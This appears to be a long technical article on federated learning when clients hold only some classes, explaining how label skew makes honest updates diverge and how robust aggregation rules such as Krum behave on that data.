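# Federated learning when each client holds only some classes, and what this does to robust aggregation

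## Federated learning, dishonest clients and data split by class

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or institutions that hold them. Each participant, called a client, trains on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them into a shared model. A client may be a phone, a hospital or a bank. Researchers at Google proposed the method in 2016 with phones in mind, because photos and typed messages are good training material but are private and very numerous. A federation may consist of five hospitals or, as in one of Google's first experiments, half a million people who wrote social-media posts.

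The server never receives the data, so it can't check them, and a dishonest or broken client can send any update it likes. Robust aggregation methods limit the damage by giving little or no weight to updates that differ from the rest. This works as long as honest clients send similar updates, but often they don't. One common reason is that each client holds only some of the classes, the categories that the model has to tell apart. For example, one hospital may treat mostly pneumonia and another mostly heart disease. These methods can therefore have trouble telling an honest client with unusual classes from an attacker.

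### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) sets out the version of federated learning that became standard. Training goes in rounds. In each round, the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model's weights w, a long list of numbers. Each chosen client trains the model on its own data and uploads the resulting weights. The server then averages the uploads in proportion to the amount of data behind each one, so a client with n_k of the chosen clients' total of n examples counts for n_k/n of the average. This average becomes the model for the next round.

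Local training can be as short as a single calculation. In this form, FedSGD, each client computes one gradient, the vector that gives for every weight how fast the model's error on the client's data would rise if that weight grew. The server averages the gradients g_k and takes one step against the average:

w_new = w − η · Σ (n_k/n) · g_k

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. If every client takes part, this step is the same as a gradient step on the pooled data, because the gradient over the pooled data is the weighted average of the clients' gradients.

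In FedAvg, each client takes many local steps before it reports to the server. A client with n_k examples that makes E passes over its data in batches of B takes E·n_k/B steps per round, so 600 images, five passes and batches of ten make 300 steps. The server then averages the clients' models. Since they all started from the same w, this is equivalent to averaging the changes in their weights and adding the result to w. The word "update" covers both a single gradient and the change in weights after local training.

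The extra local work in FedAvg is meant to reduce communication, and it does so greatly when the clients' data are alike. McMahan and colleagues tested this with honest clients on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. When the images were dealt out at random, a small network reached 99% accuracy after 20 rounds of FedAvg, compared with 626 rounds of FedSGD. When most clients held only two digits, FedAvg with the same settings needed 229 rounds and FedSGD needed 483. Averaging still worked, but most of its advantage was gone.

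### Byzantine clients and what the server receives

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way, through malice or malfunction. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to gradient descent. Its list of possible causes includes stalled processes and biases in how the data samples are distributed among the machines. Including these biases makes sense in a data centre, where an operator who distributes the data unevenly has made a mistake. In federated learning nobody distributes the data, and a client whose records cover only two classes out of ten may be following the protocol exactly.

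One Byzantine client can ruin a plain average. Suppose ten clients have equal weight and the nine honest ones all send +1 for one entry of the update. An attacker who wants the average to be −1 needs the ten numbers to add up to −10, and so sends −19. In general, with n clients, the attacker can force the average to any vector U by sending n·U minus the sum of the other updates. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the same kind of attack works against every fixed weighted sum in which the attacker's weight is not zero. The attacker must know the other updates to do this. They assume that it does, and allow several attackers to collude, so that a defence proven to work under these assumptions also works against weaker attackers. An attacker who doesn't know the other updates can still distort the average by sending an enormous vector.

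*Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes clients that tamper with the update itself from clients that train normally on falsified labels, for instance with some images of one class labelled as a similar class. It also distinguishes backdoor attacks, which leave the model's general accuracy unchanged and alter its answers only on inputs the attacker has chosen.

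The server has little information about its clients. It receives an update vector from each one, usually with the sender's identity and a count of examples, but no images, labels or list of the classes behind the update. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the server cannot check whether a client computed its update on real data. The vector does reveal something about the data. McMahan and colleagues describe a simple text model whose gradient is non-zero only for words that occur in the data, so it shows exactly which words the user has typed. Updates from larger and denser networks are harder to interpret in this way.

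Privacy measures can further limit what the server sees. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, the server can recover only the sum of the updates, so a defence that compares individual clients' updates cannot work. In other systems, a gateway merges the updates of many devices before passing them on, which also makes the gateway an attractive target. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in networks of sensors and small devices.

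### Distance, direction and what defences take for granted

When the server receives individual updates, most defences compare them by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two updates, treated as vectors with one entry per model weight. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Cosine similarity compares only the vectors' directions. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

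Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can disagree badly. The vectors (3, 0) and (30, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1 but are 27 apart, while (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) point in opposite directions but are only 0.2 apart. An attacker can therefore pass a test of direction by scaling up an honest-looking update, or pass a test of distance by sending a small update that points backwards. If the server first scales all updates to the same length, the two measures agree, because distance then depends only on the angle.

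Both numbers depend on the assumption that honest clients' updates resemble one another. Blanchard and colleagues adopt the strictest form of this assumption, modelling honest gradients as independent draws from a single distribution centred on the true gradient. Their guarantee for Krum, a rule that selects the one update closest to its neighbours, holds only if the spread of those draws is small enough compared with the length of the true gradient. They suggest using larger batches to meet this condition, since averaging over four times as many examples halves the spread. That remedy depends on all clients sampling from the same pool. If a hospital has no heart patients, using more of its own records in each batch won't make its updates more like those of a cardiac clinic.

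The assumption is still used outside the strict model. Dang and colleagues find that many of the robust rules in use rely on it, and they warn that when clients' data differ strongly, honest updates may look like outliers even without an attacker.

### IID data and the ways to depart from it

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples are random draws from one common distribution. In McMahan and colleagues' formulation, examples are assigned to clients at random, so for any model weights, the expected error on one client's data equals the overall error. Without that condition, the error on a client's data can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall error.

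Clients' data can fail to be IID for different reasons. One is label skew, in which clients differ in P(y), the share of each class y, but not in P(x|y), the distribution of inputs x, such as X-rays, within each class. Huang and colleagues define it this way and give the example of hospitals that specialise in different diseases. A pneumonia X-ray is the same kind of picture at every hospital, but some hospitals have many more of them.

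*Automating Aggregation Strategy Selection in Federated Learning* (Pang, Ergetu and colleagues, 2026) lists three other ways clients' data can differ, besides the split by class. With feature differences, the same classes look different from client to client, as when people write the same digits in different hands or cats' coats vary by region. With quantity differences, clients hold different amounts of data. With concept differences, clients disagree about the right answer, as when two people receive the same message and one files it as spam while the other keeps it.

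Definitions of these categories vary slightly between papers. *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (Jimenez, Solans and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 235 papers, also counts wrongly labelled data as label skew. For questions of security it is better to separate the two, because a client with wrong labels behaves much like one of the attackers described above. Under label skew in the narrow sense, a client's labels are correct, but it has few or no examples of some classes. A client is class-restricted if its data contain only some of the classes, which is the strong form of label skew.

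Label skew is also the form that harms ordinary averaging most. Li, Diao and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, compared four training algorithms on nine datasets, mostly with ten clients, all of them honest. Accuracy was lowest when each client held a single class and rose with the number of classes per client. Differences in quantity had little effect on FedAvg, and differences in features had little effect except on one image dataset. In practice, these forms occur together. The ten users that Li and colleagues took from Criteo, a log of clicks on display advertisements, differed both in their share of clicks and in their number of records.

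### How experiments produce class-restricted clients

Few public datasets come already divided among real clients, so researchers usually divide an ordinary dataset themselves. In the oldest method, the sorted shard, McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST images by digit, cut the sorted list into 200 shards of 300 images, and gave two shards to each of 100 clients. Most clients ended up with two digits. Each digit fills roughly 20 shards, so about one client in ten gets two shards of the same digit and has no others. They called the split "pathological" and meant it as a stress test.

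A similar split fixes the number of classes per client directly. Li and colleagues randomly assign k different classes to each client, then divide the examples of each class equally among the clients assigned to it. With k = 1, each client holds only one class. Some papers, such as that of Jimenez and colleagues, reserve the word "pathological" for this extreme case, so readers cannot tell from the word alone which split an experiment used.

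The most common method today uses the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of shares that add up to one. A number, alpha, sets how uneven the lists are. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew one list for each of 100 clients and gave each client 500 images in those proportions from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Clients approach the same mix of classes as alpha grows, and a single class each as it shrinks towards zero. Jimenez and colleagues found Dirichlet splits in 27% of the papers they surveyed and sharding in 20%. *Federated Dataset Simulation* (2026) still calls the Dirichlet split the dominant protocol.

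An alpha of 0.1 is hard to interpret without experience and hard to compare with "two shards per client". Both can be described by a client's effective number of classes, which is one divided by the sum of its squared class shares. That sum is the probability that two examples drawn at random from the client, with replacement, belong to the same class. If the client has k equally common classes, the sum is 1/k and the effective number is k. The measure also works when the shares are unequal.

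For shares from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution over C classes, the expected square of each share is (alpha + 1) / (C · (C·alpha + 1)). Adding up the C terms gives an expected sum of (alpha + 1) / (C·alpha + 1), and turning that upside down gives

effective number of classes ≈ (C·alpha + 1) / (alpha + 1)

| Split of a ten-class dataset | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|
| One class per client | 1 |
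| Dirichlet, alpha = 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Two sorted shards per client | about 1.8 |
| Two classes per client | 2 |
| Dirichlet, alpha = 0.5 | 4 |
| Dirichlet, alpha = 1 | 5.5 |
| Dirichlet, alpha = 10 | 9.2 |

By this measure, the old shard split and the popular setting of 0.1 are about equally severe. The setting of 0.5, also popular, is a much milder test. *FedAgain* (2026), a paper on robust aggregation for kidney-stone images, describes 0.5 as the classic choice.

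The figure is a rough summary of a whole population, in which some clients are far more restricted than others. It also isn't a count of the classes present: a client with 90% of its data in one class and the rest spread evenly over the other nine has an effective number of 1.2, although it holds examples of all ten. Two-shard clients have no examples of their missing classes, while Dirichlet clients often have a few examples of their rarest ones. This difference could matter for a defence that looks for rare classes.

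The alpha reported in a paper can be misread in two ways. First, papers use different notation. Hsu and colleagues multiply alpha by the overall share of each class, which is one tenth in CIFAR-10. Their alpha of 1 therefore corresponds to 0.1 in the table and gives clients 1.8 effective classes, not the 5.5 that an alpha of 1 gives in the table's notation.

The second trap is more common. Li and colleagues, and *FedAgain* after them, draw each class's split across clients rather than each client's mix of classes. The formula fits such splits only loosely. With many clients and equally large classes, the typical mix is close to the table's figures, but with five or ten clients it can be well off. The amount of data per client also becomes very uneven. At alpha 0.1 with ten classes and many clients, about one client in ten gets less than a tenth of the average amount. This makes it hard to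 separate the effects of label skew from those of unequal data quantities in an experiment.

### How far the splits resemble real data

Hsu and colleagues found the small shard-style splits in earlier papers somewhat unrealistic, because real federations have more clients and messier mixtures. A year later, the same three researchers measured real mixtures. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2020) divided two large image collections by contributor. One had 9,275 amateur naturalists and 1,203 species, and the other had 1,262 photographers and 2,028 landmarks. For each contributor, the researchers summed the absolute differences between that person's class shares and the overall shares, which gives a distance between 0 and 2. The average distance, weighted by each person's number of pictures, was 1.83 for the naturalists and 1.94 for the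 photographers.

Those are very high values. In a balanced ten-class dataset, a client with two equally common classes has a distance of 1.6, and even a client with one class has a distance of only 1.8. The same paper found that accuracy on Dirichlet splits of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 dropped sharply at distances of about 1.7 to 2.0, so the real collections fall within the range where accuracy suffers.

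The comparison makes the simulations look more realistic than it should, though, because with more than a thousand classes the distance is large for any client with few images. The naturalists contributed 13 images each on average, which can cover at most about 1% of the species, so the distance would be close to 1.98 even if the images were picked at random. The distances confirm that real clients hold a small fraction of the classes, but they don't show how much of that comes from specialised habits and how much from small collections.

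Training can still work when the distance is high. With all clients honest, plain averaging plus two adjustments (evening out the clients' sizes and carrying over part of the previous rounds' updates) brought the species model to 57.2% accuracy, against 57.9% for training on the pooled data. Natural differences between clients are also not always an obstacle to averaging. When McMahan and colleagues made each speaking role in Shakespeare a client, which they thought much closer to real applications than their digit shards, FedAvg reached its target in 41 rounds, compared with 192 on a randomly mixed version. They guessed that long local training was worthwhile because a few roles had a lot of text.

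Above all, simulated splits lack structure. A Dirichlet draw treats classes as interchangeable, so any two are equally likely to appear together, but real classes cluster. In the naturalists' data, for example, Douglas firs and red maples grow in different parts of the United States, and contributors from one region will tend to share a whole set of species. A defence that looks for groups of similar updates might do better on such data than on random mixtures, or it might reject all the updates from a small region. Class-by-class simulation can't show which. *Federated Dataset Simulation* similarly criticizes these splits for varying only the label mix, and cites earlier work in which splits based on learned image features exposed failures that class-based splits had missed, under several aggregation methods.

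There is still a fair case for simulation. Li and colleagues argue that researchers can set the severity of an artificial split and vary one factor at a time, whereas real federated datasets are hard to obtain and come in one fixed form. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, recommends using natural divisions where they exist, using a Dirichlet split as a controlled baseline, and in either case reporting how many classes the clients actually cover. Reporting class coverage takes almost no effort and would remove most of the confusion over alpha.

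### The luck of the draw

Two experiments with the same alpha can differ widely because each starts from a new random split. In *OmniMed-FL*, Debnath, Saha and Misra (2026) trained a model to recognise five chest conditions from X-rays and artificial clinical notes, with 3 to 20 simulated hospitals. They scored it by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages the results over the classes; the best score is 1. At alpha 1 the scores lay between 0.82 and 0.86 whatever the number of hospitals. At alpha 0.1 they fell to between 0.64 and 0.74, and the spread between runs grew to as much as ±0.159, with three hospitals. That figure comes from two runs, so one scored about 0.22 higher than the other under identical settings.

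Two runs are very few, and the random seed in this study also set the model's starting weights and the order of the data, so the difference between runs can't be attributed to the split alone. *FedGPS* (2025) tested five splits of CIFAR-10 at alpha 0.1 and repeated the training on each with three seeds that affected only the starting weights and the choice of clients. In some cases, changing the seed moved accuracy by two percentage points or more in either direction. *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) has evidence on the split itself, from language models that clients adapt by training a small set of added weights. Going from IID data to alpha 0.5 hardly changed the average final loss, but the spread between seeds grew at least tenfold, which the paper attributes to the random draw of the split. Both sources of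 chance therefore affect results, and under label skew the split probably has the larger effect.

A difference of two or three points between two defences at alpha 0.1 on a single split is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Hsu and colleagues averaged each FedAvg result over five different client populations, which is a more sensible minimum.

The draw matters for robust aggregation because it decides which hospitals hold which classes. Debnath and colleagues show one alpha 0.1 split in which single hospitals hold entire classes. They warn that in such a case a rule that downweights unusual updates might discard the genuine signal of a rare class, although they did not simulate attackers or test such a rule. If the rule rejects the update from the only hospital with examples of a disease, the model cannot learn that disease from any other hospital. With the next seed, three hospitals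 may share those examples, and the same rule may do no visible harm.

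## Why honest clients with different classes send different updates

If one hospital holds all the examples of a disease, its update will look unusual even if its staff label every X-ray correctly. The reason is clearest in the model's last layer, where a short calculation gives the direction in which each client moves the weights for each class. The other layers follow the same pattern more loosely, and the pattern gets stronger when clients train for many steps before sending their updates.

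### How one example changes the output layer

The earlier layers of a classifier turn each input into a list of numbers z, its features. The last layer uses them to compute a score for each class c:

s_c = w_c · z + b_c

Here w_c is the weight vector for class c, and the bias b_c is a number that raises or lowers the class's score by the same amount for every input. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_j exp(s_j), which add up to one. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, which is small when the model gives the correct class y a high probability.

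The loss can also be written as −s_y + log Σ exp(s_j), which is easy to differentiate. With respect to s_c, the first term contributes −1 if c is the correct class and 0 if it isn't, and the second term contributes p_c. So

gradient for s_c = p_c − t_c

where t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The gradient for the bias b_c is the same number, and the gradient for the weights w_c is that number times the features, (p_c − t_c) · z.

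Because training moves against the gradient, each example raises the bias of its own class by η(1 − p_y) and lowers the bias of every other class c by ηp_c, where η is the learning rate. These changes always sum to zero. An untrained model with ten classes gives each a probability of about 0.1, so one pneumonia X-ray raises the pneumonia bias by about 0.9η and lowers each of the other nine by about 0.1η.

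A client averages these changes over its data. If D_c is the share of class c among its examples, one step changes the bias of class c by

η · (D_c − average p_c)

If a client has no examples of a class, D_c is zero and p_c is still positive, so the client lowers that class's bias at every step. A client that holds the class raises the bias only if the class's share of its data exceeds the average probability the model gives the class. If flu makes up 2% of a hospital's cases and the model gives it an average probability of 10%, that hospital also lowers flu's bias. The Dirichlet clients described earlier often have a few examples of their rarest classes, but they can still lower the biases of those classes, as clients with no examples do.

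The weights behave similarly. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so their features are never negative. A client without class c then lowers each entry of w_c or leaves it unchanged. *CADIS* (2023), a method that groups clients with similar data, uses this to infer from the last layer's changes whether a client has examples of a given class.

*OvA-LP* (2025) attributes the imbalance to softmax, in which all classes share one denominator, and replaces it with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class. This stops the classes from interfering with one another, but a client without a class still lowers that class's score at every step, because the gradient of each classifier is still its predicted probability minus the label, and the client has only "no" examples for that class.

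### Two clients compared

The bias updates alone show how far apart two honest clients can be. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (Chen and Vikalo, 2023) derives the expected bias update from a client's class shares. If an untrained model gives each of C classes the probability 1/C, the expected update to the bias for class c is proportional to D_c − 1/C, where D_c is the share of the client's data in that class.

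Suppose that two clients each hold k equally frequent classes and have o of them in common. Each client raises its own classes by 1/k − 1/C and lowers all others by 1/C. Multiplying the two updates entry by entry and adding up gives an inner product of o/k² − 1/C, and the squared length of each update is 1/k − 1/C. Therefore

cosine similarity = (o/k² − 1/C) / (1/k − 1/C)

| Classes per client, out of ten | Classes in common | Cosine similarity |
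|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.6 |

With ten classes, two clients that hold opposite halves send exactly opposite updates, because each raises the scores of the five classes that the other lowers. Two clients that each hold a different single class disagree less, even though their data are more restricted. They conflict over their own two classes, but both lower the scores of the other eight, which nearly cancels the conflict.

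Euclidean distance ranks the same pairs in the opposite order. In units of the learning rate, the updates from two clients with different single classes are 1.41 apart, and those from two clients with opposite halves of the classes are 0.63 apart. The second distance is smaller because clients with more classes send shorter updates.

If the clients' classes are random subsets, two clients share k²/C classes on average, so the numerator of the formula averages zero. The cosine therefore also averages zero over all pairs of honest clients. Its standard deviation is 1/√(C − 1) for every k, which is one third with ten classes and about a tenth with a hundred. Negative values are common. For example, when each client holds two of ten classes, 28 of the 45 possible pairs of classes share nothing with a given pair, so 62% of client pairs have a cosine of −0.25.

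### What the example leaves out

The biases are a tiny part of a network, and looking only at them overstates how much honest clients disagree. When all classes are equally common overall, an untrained model's predictions already match the overall class shares, so the honest bias updates average to zero and reflect only the differences between clients. Updates to the other parameters usually also have a component that the clients share.

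For the last layer's weights, the cosine between two clients' updates also depends on the features. If every class had the same features, the weights would give the same cosines as the biases. If all images in a class had the same feature vector, and the vectors of different classes were equally long and at right angles, the cosine would be o/k, which is 0 for clients with no class in common and 0.5 for clients that share one of their two classes. Real features usually fall between these cases. Training tends to separate the classes' features, which should move the clients' last-layer updates away from opposite directions and towards right angles.

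The model also makes fewer mistakes later in training. Chen and Vikalo's formula includes the average probability that the model wrongly gives to each class, which falls with the loss. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the classes, the bias update gets shorter but keeps its direction.

The clients with opposite halves in the table can therefore still learn together. *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) gave one client the digits 0 to 4 and another the digits 5 to 9, and trained for 1,000 rounds. The clients' updates shrank along with the server's, as expected when one model can serve both clients. In a comparison run, the clients had random digits but some labels were swapped between them, and the largest client update stopped shrinking and even grew. Two honest clients may therefore send conflicting updates early in training even though one model can serve both, but the conflict persists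 if they disagree about the labels.

Measurements on whole networks confirm that clients with uneven data tend to have unusual gradients. Chen and Vikalo simulated 250 clients, whose data ranged from almost single-class to almost evenly split between classes, on CIFAR-10 and on FMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Over 500 rounds, they measured how far each client's gradient was from that of an extra simulated client that held all the clients' data. The gap was larger for clients whose class shares had lower entropy, meaning that their data were more concentrated in a few classes.

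How much honest clients' updates can differ depends on how much the gradients of their classes differ. In *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on Iris, a dataset of measurements from three species of flower, and computed a separate gradient for each species at each step. The angles between these gradients often exceeded 90 degrees, and the gradients for versicolour and virginica, two species that are hard to tell apart, were at times nearly opposite. The network was trained on pooled data rather than across clients, so these differences came from the classes.

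### One corner per class

Bao and He (2022), in *BOBA*, give a general description that covers every layer. Let γ_c be the expected gradient of the whole model on examples of class c. A client's gradient is an average over its examples, and these can be grouped by class. Under label skew, examples of one class come from the same distribution at every client, so all clients have the same γ_c. The expected gradient of an honest client is therefore

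Σ D_c · γ_c

A hospital whose cases are 70% pneumonia and 30% heart disease has an expected gradient of 0.7 times the pneumonia gradient plus 0.3 times the heart disease gradient. Only the weights in this sum differ between hospitals.

The possible weighted averages of the class gradients form a simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Each corner is the gradient of one class. The update from a client with one class is at a corner, from a client with two classes on the edge between two corners, and from a client with all classes inside the simplex. The average of all honest updates is also inside if every class is present. If every client has only one class, the honest updates form one cluster at each corner, and the average that the server should compute is in a region with no honest updates.

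With ten classes, the simplex has nine dimensions, however many weights the model has. Bao and He checked this on MNIST with 100 honest clients, two sorted shards each, and a network of about 200,000 weights. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Most of the variation between the clients' gradients fell in the first nine directions. With IID data, the variation was far smaller and was not concentrated in any direction.

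This is a meaningful test because 100 points could spread over up to 99 dimensions. The result is less useful when classes outnumber clients. Ten clients always fit into nine dimensions, even if their updates are pure noise, and with the 1,203 species in the naturalists' collection, the result would restrict the updates only if well over a thousand clients took part in each round. The description also assumes that classes look the same everywhere. If hospitals use different scanners, each has its own pneumonia gradient, so the pneumonia corner is no longer a single point. Bao and He point out that the same algebra holds if the common ingredients are hidden categories other than class labels, such as combinations of disease and scanner. Using these categories adds corners.

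The difference between two clients' expected gradients is the sum of (D_c − D′_c) · γ_c over the classes, where D and D′ are the clients' class shares and γ_c is the expected gradient for class c. The difference is zero if the shares are the same, and largest when the clients hold different classes whose gradients are far apart. An honest client can therefore be far from the average without being wrong. The later defence relies on this geometry.

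### Sampling noise and class mix

Actual updates lie only near the simplex because each client computes its gradient on a limited sample. Bao and He therefore split an honest client's deviation from the average into two parts. Sampling noise is the difference between the gradient a client sends and its own expected gradient. The class-mix difference is the difference between that expected gradient and the average over all honest clients. Larger batches reduce only the sampling noise.

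The bias example allows an exact comparison. For a client with k equally common classes and a batch of B random examples, the expected squared size of the noise is (1 − 1/k)/B, and the squared class-mix difference is 1/k − 1/C. In units of the squared learning rate, ten classes give these values:

| Classes held | Noise, batch of 1 | Noise, batch of 10 | Noise, batch of 100 | Class-mix difference |
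|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0 |

With a batch of one, the total squared distance from the average is 0.9 in every row, because a client that trains on one image at a time uses only one class in each step, even if its full dataset is balanced. With batches of 100, the balanced client is very close to the average, while the two-class client is still about 0.4 away in squared distance, nearly all because of its class mix. The class-restricted clients' updates are also less noisy than the balanced client's, so they may be very consistent and still far from the average.

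Honest clients' updates can differ widely in direction even when their data is IID, so a low similarity in a single round is poor evidence of unusual data and even poorer evidence of an attack. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) compared honest updates pair by pair, with no attackers present. Under FedSGD, the cosine similarities varied widely and many were negative, with both IID and non-IID data. *Towards Efficient Scheduling of Federated Mobile Devices under Computational and Statistical Heterogeneity* (2020) compared clients' gradients with the global update on CIFAR-10, using a diversity scale where values near 1 mean the two are almost at right angles. One outlying client scored just over 0.95, but the IID clients were not much better aligned, with an average of 0.9.

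Blanchard and colleagues' remedy of larger batches therefore has a limit. Erbani and colleagues prove that as the amount of data goes to infinity, each client's gradient converges to its own value, and under label skew these values generally differ. For this reason, the analysis in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses two constants, one to bound the noise and one to bound the distance between a client's true gradient and the global one.

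A client's noise also changes every round, while its class mix stays the same unless its data change. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) measured something close to this on CIFAR-10. It identified the circuit for each class, meaning the parts of the network that matter most for recognising it, and computed the overlap between circuits as the share of parts in common. From one round to the next, a client's circuits overlapped by about 0.85 to 0.92 however skewed the data were. Between different clients, the overlap was about 0.80 with IID data but only 0.45 at alpha 0.05, so each client had settled on its own way of recognising the classes.

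### What many local steps add

All clients in a FedAvg round start from the same model, but after one local step each client's model is slightly different and already favours that client's classes. Each client computes its next gradient from its own updated model, and the differences accumulate.

If a client with two of ten classes trains only its biases for the 300 steps of the earlier FedAvg example, with a learning rate of 0.1, the combined probability that the model gives those two classes rises from 20% to about 94% for every input. By then the biases have moved about 80 times as far as in the first step, so two clients with no class in common are about 80 times as far apart as they were after one step. The growth slows during training because the missing classes have less and less probability left to lose.

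In a full network, the weights for the missing classes change too. *MAP* (2024) describes how these weights become inaccurate over many local steps without examples, which makes the clients' models hard to combine. *SphereFed* (2022) found that as data became less IID, the clients' weight vectors for the same class pointed in less similar directions and differed more in length.

Direction is a better test than distance of whether clients are drifting apart, because distance also grows with the progress they share over many steps. Local training averages out noise, which makes update directions more alike, but it also amplifies differences in class mix, which makes them less alike. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* shows both effects. With IID data, FedAvg updates pointed in almost identical directions, while FedSGD gradients were scattered.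 With non-IID data, the FedAvg updates were less similar. *Clustered Federated Learning* likewise found that updates from three epochs of local training seemed to separate clients with different data better than single full gradients did. Longer local training makes it easier to group clients by their data, but it harms a defence that expects all honest clients to send similar updates.

The gap is largest in the later layers. *No Fear of Heterogeneity* (2021) trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and compared each layer's outputs across the clients' models. The outputs were less similar with non-IID data than with IID data in every layer, and least similar in the last. *PLayer-FL* (2025) found that after just one epoch, the early layers still behaved much alike across clients, but the later ones did not. In *FedBABU* (2021), clients started from a common model and trained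 it on their own data for 20 epochs. Their feature layers stayed similar while their last layers diverged.

The last layer's weights also show which classes each client holds. *FedClust* (2024) gave some of its ten clients classes 1 to 5 of CIFAR-10 and the rest classes 6 to 10, the same split as in the bias example. The distances between the clients' last-layer weights reflected the two groups.

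*Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018) compared the weights after one round of FedAvg with those from ordinary training on the pooled data. As the clients' class mixes moved away from the overall mix, the difference grew in every layer, but most in the first convolutional layer and the last layer. This is compatible with what the later studies found about the early layers, because those studies mostly measured the layers' outputs, and two early layers with different weights can still extract similar features. But defences that compare raw updates depend on the weights, so it isn't safe to assume that honest clients will send similar updates for the early layers.

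The last layer's update gives the clearest evidence of a client's classes, but most defences compare whole updates, in which that layer may be a small part. In Bao and He's MNIST network, it has about 2,000 of the 200,000 weights. Its influence on the comparison depends on how much its weights change relative to the rest, which varies with the model and the stage of training, so the other weights may obscure that evidence.

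Local training also changes what the average of client updates estimates. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (Charles, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) points out that when each client sends a single gradient, the average estimates the gradient on all clients' data, and adding clients makes the estimate more precise. When clients send multi-step updates, the average generally estimates something else, so adding clients reduces its randomness without bringing it closer to the overall gradient.

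Charles and colleagues tested this on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, treating each forum user as a client and training a model to predict the next word. After a few rounds, FedAvg updates were on average almost at right angles to one another, so the length of their average fell with the square root of the number of clients. Under FedSGD, it fell only slightly as clients were added, which suggests that the individual gradients had more in common. The FedSGD gradients described above were scattered, but here each client computed its gradient on all its data, which removes the noise from small batches. Forum users differ in topic and style as well as vocabulary, so missing classes can't account for the whole effect. The researchers found similar results on their other tasks, which included image classification.

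Each round had 50 clients. If 50 honest clients send updates of equal length that are all at right angles to each other, each update has a cosine similarity of only 0.14 with their average, and its distance from that average is 99% of its own length.

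## What distance-based and median rules do when nobody attacks

A server that uses a robust aggregation rule applies it in every round, because there is no sure way to tell whether anyone is attacking. With IID data, this changes the result little, because the most typical update, the middle value and the average are all close together. When each client holds only some classes, a rule that selects a typical update or takes a middle value can produce a result far from the average, even if all the clients are honest.

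### Five rules and seven honest hospitals

Most comparisons include Krum, Multi-Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. To see how these rules differ, suppose seven honest hospitals train a model together. Three treat only pneumonia and send the update (1, 0, 0), two treat only heart disease and send (0, 1, 0), and two treat only flu and send (0, 0, 1). The average is (0.43, 0.29, 0.29), so each disease influences the model in proportion to the number of hospitals that treat it.

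Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, returns one client's update and discards the rest. With n clients and a declared number of attackers f, the server scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest score. With seven hospitals and f = 1, each update has four neighbours. The squared distance between two hospitals is 0 if they have the same disease and 2 if they don't. A pneumonia hospital has two neighbours at 0 and two at 2, so its score is 4. A heart or flu hospital has one neighbour at 0 and three at 2, so its score is 6. Krum therefore returns (1, 0, 0), and the four heart and flu hospitals have no influence on the result. Declaring f = 0 raises the scores to 6 and 8 but doesn't change the choice.

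Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum requires at least 2f + 3 clients, which small federations may not have. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) notes that with four clients the score is defined only for f = 1, and then each update has a single neighbour. The two updates closest to each other then always tie for the lowest score, so Krum returns one of them. With two general hospitals and two specialist hospitals that have different specialties, it would probably never choose a specialist.

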